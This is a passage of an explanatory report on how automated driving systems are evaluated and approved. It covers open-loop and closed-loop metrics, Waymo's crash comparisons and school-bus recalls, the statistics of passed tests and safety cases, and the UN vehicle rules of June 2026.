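A good network would correct the drift, but this one has seen few examples of how to recover because it learned from people who mostly stay in the middle of the lane. Suppose it makes a wrong decision with probability ε = 0.0001 while the car is somewhere familiar. A one-minute recording contains *T* = 600 decisions, each starting from where the human was, so the expected number of wrong decisions is ε*T* = 0.06. When the network drives, its first mistake may take the car somewhere unfamiliar. In the worst case it never recovers and every later decision is wrong, so the expected number is about ε*T*²/2 = 18, which is 300 times as many.

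### Whether open-loop scores predict driving

The traditional open-loop score is displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the one the human took. It can rate a safe plan worse than a dangerous one. If the human changed lanes to pass a parked van, a plan that changes lanes a second earlier may be 2 m away from the recorded path and still be safe, while a plan that is only 30 cm away may clip the van.

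*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla and colleagues, 2018) reported that two networks with the same prediction error can differ greatly in how well they drive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews later findings. In 2023, Dauner and others found no meaningful correlation between displacement errors and closed-loop driving, and the entry that ranked first in the open-loop part of that year's nuPlan Challenge did poorly in closed-loop tests. In another experiment, a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration achieved a state-of-the-art open-loop score.

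NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, still plays back recorded traffic that doesn't react, but it checks what a four-second plan would lead to instead of how closely it matches the human's path. Its basic score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12,

where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. If a plan is perfect except that it makes only half the possible progress, it scores (5 + 2 + 2.5)/12 = 0.79. If it leaves the road, it scores zero.

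Wang and colleagues collected published results for research systems tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. The Bench2Drive driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. The table shows the eight systems with complete data.

| System | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM progress | Bench2Drive driving score | Routes without infractions |
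|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 | 16% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 | 31% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 50% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 50% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 42% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 70% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 60% |

The rank correlation between the two overall scores is 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Displacement error correlated much less closely with the driving score. For the seven systems with displacement data, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36, although their published figures give about −0.14, and neither value is distinguishable from zero.

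So NAVSIM is an improvement, but the correlation of 0.90 was computed from only eight systems, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement also comes from the three weakest systems, which are in the same order on both benchmarks. Among the five systems with the highest NAVSIM scores, which are the ones a developer would be choosing between, the correlation is only 0.6.

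Of NAVSIM's components, progress was the best single predictor of the driving score (0.83). Avoiding collisions was a weak predictor (0.45), probably because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which they say earned penalties for slow driving. That explanation doesn't fit their data very well, because VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM and still beat it on Bench2Drive. Slow driving also doesn't affect the driving score under the version of the Bench2Drive rules used for these results. Wang and colleagues also suggest that small deviations build up in the closed loop, which seems a better explanation, though nobody has shown that this happened with SafeDrive.

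Bench2Drive scores depend a good deal on the rules used. Hydra-NeXt scores 73.9 under one set and 65.9 under another that counts slow driving. Bench2Drive also runs in a simulator, so a high correlation with its scores does not establish a correlation with driving on real roads.

Open-loop scores are more dependable for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite work by a Waymo team in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together along a regular curve as the team added data and computing power to a fixed architecture. The relationship did not hold across architectures. A company can therefore use recordings to screen successive versions of its own network with less risk of error than an outsider ranking rival systems.

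### What an intervention count measures

In supervised driving, a human takeover is called an *intervention*, or disengagement. The system's errors can build up as they would in service, but the supervisor usually takes over before they lead to an incident. An intervention therefore records the supervisor's judgement that the car was about to do something wrong, but not whether it would have.

In a hypothetical example, an ADS drives 100,000 km and gets into 40 situations that would worry a careful supervisor. If the supervisor never intervened, the ADS would have recovered from 36 of them and crashed in four.

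| What counts | Interventions | Distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Every takeover by a cautious supervisor | 40 | 2,500 km |
| Every takeover by a relaxed supervisor | 10 | 10,000 km |
| Only takeovers that end in a crash when simulated without the supervisor | 4 | 25,000 km |

The same software looks ten times as good in the last row as in the first. The last row is closest to what people want to know, but it relies on the simulations that Waymo described as not definitive. Reporting rules can also differ on whether to count a tap on the accelerator, a takeover for a passenger's comfort or a handover that the ADS requested.

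The route has just as much influence. Suppose the ADS needs an intervention every 1,000 km in the city and every 20,000 km on motorways. If half the distance is in the city, the average is one intervention per 1,900 km. If the company cuts the city share to a tenth, the average becomes one per 6,900 km without any change to the software.

For these reasons, a ranking of companies by distance per intervention means very little. A company can learn more from its own trend if it keeps its routes, supervisor training and counting rule the same. Even then, supervisors who rarely have to act probably become less attentive, so a falling count may partly reflect their inattention. Individual interventions are usually more useful than the total, because each one gives engineers a situation they can reconstruct and test.

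Human judgement can still play a part when there is no supervisor in the car. In Waymo's driverless cars, the automated driving system can request information or advice from a human remote assistant.

### Waymo's crash record

In driverless operation, researchers can count the outcomes of the system's choices. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites Waymo's disclosures, which report a total of 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026.

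The main comparisons with human drivers come from two groups, both of which included Waymo employees. Kusano and others compared the crashes that Waymo had to report to the federal government with human crash rates, adjusted for vehicle type, road type and crashes that people never report. Di Lillo and others compared liability insurance claims with a human benchmark for the same postal areas.

| Comparison | Miles | Outcome | Waymo's rate against humans |
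|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and others, 2024 | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% lower |
| Kusano and others, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crashes with a reported injury | 80% lower |
| Di Lillo and others, 2024 | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% lower |
| Di Lillo and others, 2024 | 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | 92% lower |

When Waymo's cars were compared only with newer human-driven cars that had modern driver assistance, the reductions in claims were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come from comparing new cars with old ones. In 2025, Kusano and others extended their comparison to 56.7 million miles, split it into 11 types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. By December 2025, Waymo was claiming 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall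 software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NPR also reported that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

The precision of such figures depends mostly on the number of crashes. If a benchmark predicts 25 serious crashes and the fleet has two, the reduction is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 99%, counting only chance variation in the number of crashes. There is still little data on deaths. At the US rate of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average only two or three deaths in 200 million miles.

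The human crash rate is harder to establish. People often don't report minor crashes, whereas an operator under a federal reporting order must, so researchers add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figures. If, in an extreme case, they had doubled those figures when no increase was needed, the 55% reduction in police-reported crashes would shrink to 10%, while the 80% reduction in injury crashes would still be 60%. The injury results are therefore more reliable. The insurance results don't depend on this estimate, but they are based on liability claims, which leave out most crashes that were somebody else's fault.

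*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, which requires no mileage figures. It also repeats the comparison under different assumptions about which crashes the police would have recorded. If human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 30 of them at junctions, and an ADS has 45 over the same distance, three of them at junctions, the junction share is 30% for the humans and 7% for the ADS. The paper's results agree in direction with the reductions that Kusano and others found at junctions and in single-vehicle crashes. But the mix can't show that the total number of crashes fell, because an ADS with ten times as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix as human drivers.

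None of these results applies to other companies' systems. Chen and Shladover (2024) at least cover two operators, Waymo and the now defunct Cruise, and compare their driverless cars with Uber drivers and supervised test cars in San Francisco. Limiting the comparison to one city removes some of the differences in roads and traffic that complicate national benchmarks.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

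In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing its flashing red lights and stop arm. Georgia has similar rules, and in September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a driverless Waymo breaking them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to the company, describes the incident. The car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and crossed in front of it, near students getting off. It then turned left around the bus and drove past the stop arm on the other side. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, it reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done this before.

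Waymo explained the cause in a December filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The ADS has features that stop it from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo says these features did no harm around school buses until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on because the ADS determined that the car was in the way.

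The first case Waymo attributes to this fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the school bus. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the behaviour. Waymo validated a fix and installed it between 5 and 17 November, so the ADS no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault, with the last citation on 14 November.

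The violations continued. On 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo that its updates were "clearly not working as intended" and demanded that it stop driving during school travel hours, from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and 3 to 7 in the afternoon (Austin ISD, 2025). The district had documented 19 cases by then. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo kept driving during those hours. The district's police chief said in a statement to Fox Business that on 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute.

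The district then offered its own buses for testing. Waymo brought two cars to a car park and spent four hours with seven buses from different manufacturers. An official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

One later case had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

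Blad reports that by late January, Austin had counted 23 cases and Atlanta nine. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Opening the inquiry does not mean that NHTSA found the fix had failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency is keeping the total count confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the rate fell.

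Waymo may be right that its cars now do better around school buses than people do. It says they handle thousands of encounters a week, and human drivers did poorly in the scene on 12 January. But nobody can calculate a violation rate without knowing how often each vehicle has met a stopped school bus, a figure NHTSA has requested. Austin's school police also told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people rarely reoffend after a ticket, whereas the Waymos "were not learning". Because the cars share software, a fault stays in all of them until the company finds and repairs it.

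If the ADS had passed a school-bus test in July, the August update would have made the result out of date, although Waymo says the features for making way had not changed. Rerunning the test might not have caught the fault, which appeared only when the ADS calculated that it was blocking another road user. A test with a parked bus and no other traffic could easily have missed it. The fault was probably also rare. An ADS that wrongly passes one bus in 1,000 will get through 100 independent test cases without a failure about 90% of the time.

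Fixing the identified cause did not solve the problem, because there were evidently others. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had been recording cases since May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blames. On 12 January the car did stop, so a test of the onboard software alone might have counted as a pass. The test should also have covered the remote assistant, the question on the screen and what the assistant could see of the bus.

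The crash comparisons leave out these incidents because Waymo's cars hit nobody in them. A fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still lack a competency that every learner driver has to show.

Waymo found other gaps in service besides school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company recalled its software in May 2026 because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. In June it recalled the software again over construction zones on freeways. According to the June filing with NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, began updating the cars on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. The Albanian news site Albeu, in *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë*, reports that California barred the company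 from the state's freeways in November after cars had entered closed sections. If that is correct, the June repair also failed to solve the problem.

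## What passed tests can prove, and how safety cases use them

An ADS with a rare fault, such as driving past one stopped school bus in 1,000, will usually pass 100 test cases. An approval authority has to reason in the other direction, from the 100 passed cases to how high the failure rate could still be.

### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the probability that the ADS fails a case drawn at random from the situations it will meet. The probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester rules out every value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is

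p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 passes the limit is about 3%, so the record is compatible with an ADS that ignores one school bus in 34.

The Tesla on the Michigan track passed ten cases, too few for the approximation to be accurate. If the researchers had drawn the cases at random, the exact formula shows that the car could still have failed in up to 26% of such situations. For each of the two competencies, with five cases, the limit is 45%. But the researchers chose the cases by risk level, so neither figure strictly applies. Passing hard cases would prove more than passing random ones if the ADS were rational in the sense of Li and colleagues, but its rationality would need separate evidence.

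The same calculation works for deaths per mile. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an ADS does no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. A single death along the way raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

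Waymo's record shows that a fleet can now drive such distances, but doing so takes time. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's fleet was driving in late 2025, 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years. The calculation also assumes a single unchanged system. If the fleet received new software every month, about 32 versions would share those miles, and each would drive only about 9 million.

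It also assumes that the miles resemble the ones the ADS will drive later. Miles driven only in dry cities, for example, provide no evidence of how the ADS will drive in snow.

The trials must also be independent. Autoware had no collisions in 150 runs with pedestrians at a crosswalk, but those runs covered only 50 cases, three times each. If the repeats nearly always end the same way, the tester has evidence from 50 trials, and the limit on the collision rate is 5.8% rather than the 2% that 150 independent trials would give.

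### Counting what the assessor already believed

The probability that a system is safe depends on both the test results and what the assessor had reason to believe before testing, so a 95% confidence level does not mean that the system is safe with 95% probability. If the design is simple and the maker careful, a short test record without failures may be enough to justify believing that the system is safe. Bayesian inference combines such prior beliefs with the test results, but it normally requires the assessor to assign a prior probability to every possible death rate. An optimistic choice of these probabilities can produce the desired conclusion with almost no support from the tests.

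*Conservative Bayesian inference*, a method from software reliability research, requires much less. The assessor makes one statement about the system, and the method assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem in 2019.

Let p now be the human death rate per mile and ε a tenth of it. Suppose the assessor believes, with probability θ, that the true rate of the ADS is no higher than ε. The least favourable version of this belief puts all of θ exactly at ε. It puts the rest only just above p, where the ADS is too dangerous but is as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a death, the probability that the rate is acceptable is then at least

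θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = [ln 19 − ln(θ/(1 − θ))]/(p − ε).

| Prior belief θ that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human one | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |

An assessor who starts 50% confident needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, while one who starts 95% confident needs none, and the conclusion then comes entirely from the prior belief. A single death removes the method's guarantee unless the assessor can also justify a lower limit on the rate, because the least favourable prior puts all of θ on a rate of exactly zero, which the death rules out.

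A figure like 90% is difficult to defend. Traditionally, the justification comes from engineering rigour. Nolte and colleagues describe how a disciplined design process builds a strong prior that a system is safe, which tests then confirm or refute. They cite the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who has argued that machine learning breaks this process because nobody derives a network's weights step by step from a specification. Nolte and colleagues also attribute the breakdown to the open road.

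Both points weaken the prior. An assessor can inspect how a company chose its training data and how it reacts to failures. This gives some evidence of safety, but it is hard to see how it could support 90% confidence in a rate of one death per billion miles.

### Situations missing from the suite

Scenario suites are also limited to situations that somebody thought of. Suppose a suite covers 99% of the situations on the road and the ADS passes 3,000 random draws from it. The tester can then be 95% confident that the failure rate within the suite is below 0.1%. More draws from the suite would not reveal failures in the missing 1%. If the ADS fails in a fifth of those situations, they add 0.2 percentage points to its overall failure rate, twice the limit established for the suite.

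The international standard ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) explains as concerning hazards from performance limitations and foreseeable misuse. These hazards can arise even when every part of the car works as its makers intended. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a failed brake sensor. ISO 21448 divides scenarios according to whether the developer knows them and whether the system behaves safely in them.

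| | Safe behaviour | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Known scenario | The car waits behind a school bus, as engineers have checked | Engineers have found that the car drives past the bus when it is blocking another road user |
| Unknown scenario | A mattress falls off a lorry, and the car would stop, but nobody has tried it | The car would drive past the bus when blocking someone, and nobody has noticed |

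The developer repairs known unsafe behaviour, or narrows the ODD so that the situation no longer arises, and keeps looking for undiscovered unsafe behaviour. A passed suite is evidence about the first row. Failure searches and road driving can move cases from the second row to the first, but neither shows how many remain in the second.

The remaining ones may matter more than their rarity suggests. Koopman has argued that surprises on the road could have a "heavy tail", with very many kinds of hazard that are each extremely rare. For example, two hypothetical systems could both fail ten times per million miles. One might have ten faults that each cause a failure once per million miles, while the other has 100,000 faults that each cause a failure once per ten billion miles.

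After ten million miles, each system has failed about 100 times. The first system's engineers have seen each of its ten faults about ten times, and repairing them all removes the risk. The second system's engineers have seen about 100 different faults. Repairing those removes only 0.1 per cent of the risk, and about 100 new faults will appear in the next ten million miles.

The list of failures gives some indication of which case applies. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good puts the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind at roughly

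(number of kinds seen exactly once)/(number of failures so far).

The estimate is close to 0 for the first system and close to 1 for the second. It depends on engineers agreeing about which incidents are of the same kind, and the Apollo studies show how much they could disagree, since Kim and colleagues traced 520 failures to 15 causes. Still, a falling total should not reassure a company if nearly all its incidents are of kinds it hasn't seen before.

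### After a software update

Waymo's August 2025 release is a documented case of an update that took an ability away, and Autoware's two lost competencies may be another.

Research on image recognition has found the same thing in trained networks generally. A new network can have higher accuracy than the old one and still misclassify images that the old one got right. Yan and colleagues (2021) call these errors *negative flips*. If the old version of an ADS passes 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one passes 970, the new one may have passed 35 cases that the old one failed and failed 15 that the old one passed. Average scores don't show this, so engineers have to compare the versions case by case, and the 15 new failures may well matter more than the 35 new passes.

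Even a complete rerun of the tests can miss a rare new fault. If an update introduces a failure in one of every 1,000 encounters with school buses, 1,000 new random encounters have only a 63% chance of revealing it. The tester needs 3,000 encounters to raise that chance to 95%.

Restarting the mileage count after each release would make any proof from mileage impossible, so developers want to carry over some of the old evidence. One way is to run the old and new versions on the same recordings and look for differences. If they plan the same path in 99% of situations, testers can concentrate on the other 1%. This is a reasonable way to choose tests, but the comparison is open-loop, so matching plans do not prove matching behaviour on the road.

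Regulators have not settled how much retesting an update requires. According to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the Netherlands proposed an audited "AI management system" in October 2026 covering data, training, validation and changes, partly to spare manufacturers a new approval for every model update. This would be practical but risky, since the school-bus fault arrived in an update that had presumably gone through Waymo's own process.

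### Tests that the maker knows in advance

Manufacturers build to published tests. In 2012 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began crashing cars so that only the front corner on the driver's side hit the barrier, and carmakers improved their cars' performance. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had its top rating for the driver's side. Only one would have earned the same rating.

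Tuning of this kind takes less effort with a learned system, because the developer can add the published cases to the training data. It can also happen without any intent to cheat, since engineers who repair every failed case and rerun the same suite until it passes end up with a system fitted to that suite.

The effect is not always large. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for two image-recognition benchmarks that had been in use for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and by 11 to 14 on the other, but the networks with the best old scores also had the best new ones. They attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning on the old ones.

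An authority can keep its cases secret until the day of the test, but each case stays secret for only one test, because a manufacturer that fails will want to know why. A more durable method is to publish the ranges of a logical scenario and draw the concrete values at random on the day. Knowing the ranges then helps a manufacturer only if it makes its ADS drive well throughout them, which is the purpose of the test. Random draws also satisfy an assumption of the 3/n limit, at least for that scenario.

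The authority must also count attempts. An ADS that fails 10% of cases has a 12% chance of passing 20 random ones. If its maker may repeat the test up to ten times, with 20 new random cases each time, the chance of at least one pass is 73%. A certificate that lists only the successful attempt is therefore very weak evidence of a low failure rate.

### How a safety case uses a pass

Passed tests support a claim of safety only when someone explains how they relate to driving on the road. A safety case is meant to contain that explanation. *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) describes a safety case as claims about the system, evidence, and a rationale that connects the two. Whoever writes the safety case divides large claims into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly.

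For example, a company might claim that its ADS stays stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out. It could divide this into three smaller claims:

- the ADS recognises the bus, the lights and the arm
- it stays stopped until the arm folds back
- remote assistants, if the ADS contacts them, answer correctly.

For the second claim, the company might offer 3,000 simulated encounters without a violation. This alone supports a limit of 0.1% on the violation rate in simulated encounters of that kind. In its rationale, the company has to explain why the simulated buses and traffic resemble real ones, how it chose the encounters, and why results from an earlier software version still apply.

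A good safety case also records what could be wrong with it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes *Assurance 2.0*, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that records such doubts and calls them "defeaters". A defeater for the school-bus claim would be that the ADS wasn't blocking anyone in any of the 3,000 runs. Somebody still has to think of it, so safety cases have the same weakness as scenario suites, but an outside reader has a chance to notice what was missed.

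Small doubts add up. If the main claim depends on 20 smaller ones and the company is 99% sure of each, then in the worst case it can be only 80% sure that all of them hold. If the doubts are independent, it can be about 82% sure.

The main claim in a safety case is usually that the system presents no unreasonable risk, and a crash rate covers only part of this. Koopman and Widen want an ADS to satisfy several criteria, including a favourable overall risk compared with human drivers, not shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and not driving negligently. On their view, an excellent injury record would not excuse driving past stopped school buses. This seems right to the extent that the public and the courts also refuse to excuse a human driver's negligence because of a good record.

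The company writes the safety case for its own product, which is an obvious weakness. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025) called US developers "essentially self-regulated" in the absence of federal rules. It reported that the truck developer Aurora would not launch driverless trucks until its safety case was fully closed. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) includes a question for regulators on whether the applicant's safety case has passed an audit by qualified independent auditors.

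### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for two texts that make the safety case central to approval. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that only UN Regulations are binding and that participating countries recognise each other's approvals under them.

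No. 185 is not in force yet. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but No. 185 was still a draft in a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object within six months, it will be adopted and take effect around 30 January 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides how much of No. 26 to put into its own law. According to a US notice in the Federal Register, a country that finds it cannot put No. 26 into its law must say so in writing.

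Both texts require a safety case and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They also require a *safety management system*, the company's procedures for finding and controlling hazards from design to retirement. Auditors examine this system. Manufacturers must monitor the vehicles in service and report to the authorities.

The requirements for driving are broad. The January 2026 draft, which the law firm Sidley quotes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The ADS must also "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. These requirements describe competencies an ADS needs, but Sidley points out that the draft sets no objective, quantitative thresholds. No finite test could show that an ADS will never cause a collision, so in practice the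 authority has to decide whether the safety case shows that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The draft requires the manufacturer to show that its simulation tools are credible and that it understands their limits. The authority judges whether each test environment suits its purpose, and may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. This is one of the more important provisions, because two simulators can produce very different results for the same scenario. It would be stronger if it stated an acceptable margin of error, such as a maximum share of simulated passes that turn out to be failures on the track.

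An explanation that the European Commission proposed for No. 185 in April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), lets the assessor choose scenarios for the authority's own tests using the ODD, the description of the system and the claims in its safety case. The scenarios can lie within the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and the assessor may run them in simulation if the simulator is suitable. Because the manufacturer cannot know all the cases in advance, these tests give some protection against tuning the system to pass them.

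The scope of these duties depends on definitions. In May 2026 experts discussed a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to count animals as "other road users". An annex to the draft already lists animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists. But some experts wondered whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

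Monitoring in service is supposed to catch what the tests missed. Nolte and colleagues argue that evidence of an underestimated risk should trigger a new assessment and, in severe cases, ground the fleet. Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so the European Commission has studied possible warning signs in 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study of human drivers. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identifies the crash 88% of the time, and time to collision 83%.

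Those are good results for human drivers. They may not carry over to an ADS, because an ADS can fail in other ways. Autoware keeps a long following gap and would do very well on the first measure, yet it hit most of the pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

### Audited arguments or fixed tests

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on management, safety cases and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Critics say this approach leaves too much to manufacturers, who define the ODD, write the safety case, run most of the tests and collect the data from the road. An authority with a small staff may struggle to find the weak step in an argument that hundreds of engineers have spent years preparing.

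The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) has raised an objection of this kind to draft EU rules, though not to No. 185. If an approval covers several countries, the car must follow the traffic rules of each. ETSC says an audit is not enough to prove this and wants road tests in those countries, including a physical check that the car detects when it crosses a border. It also objects that the draft requires anticipatory driving but includes no explicit assessment of it.

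Defenders can reply that fixed tests with a pass mark would prove little. Passing a list of 100 cases supports an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate at best, and a weaker claim if the manufacturer has prepared for those cases. The list contains only situations that the regulator thought of. It would also give every manufacturer the same target, whatever the weak points of its system. Pretschner and colleagues saw the same mistake in standard suites of recorded drives.

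Fixed tests suit automated valet parking under the EU's new rules because the car moves at no more than 30 km/h in a limited area. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lists test scenarios step by step. In one of them, the tester places an object in the car's path in eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or near the top of a downward ramp. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand additional scenarios.

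Even here, the manufacturer specifies the test object. It is the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a manufacturer specified a child 110 cm tall, a car that fails to detect smaller children could pass this test, unless the authority used its power to add conditions.

The reply about fixed tests is correct, but it does not show that audits are sufficient. A modest number of tests can easily expose a failure rate that is far too high, even though it cannot prove that a rate is very low. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that the ADS handles cut-ins throughout a certain range of gaps and speeds. If the ADS fails in 5% of those cut-ins, 60 tests drawn at random from that range have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. An authority that drew its own cases this way could catch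 exaggerated claims with few tests. The proposed explanation of the UN text allows this but does not seem to require it.

China is already drafting mandatory national standards with more specific technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). NHTSA is updating its guidance on safety cases and behavioural competencies and is taking comments until July 2027. The guidance will remain voluntary. Guidance on applying both UN texts could be ready for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

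The UN texts still have gaps. In autumn 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment, as well as assessments that match no requirement. For end-to-end systems, Japan raised concerns about hidden decision-making, results that testers cannot reproduce, and accidents whose cause investigators cannot trace. It proposed that the drafting group first identify the problems, then discuss whether such systems need separate requirements, and only then amend the text. The group's final proposals for amendments are due by January 2029.
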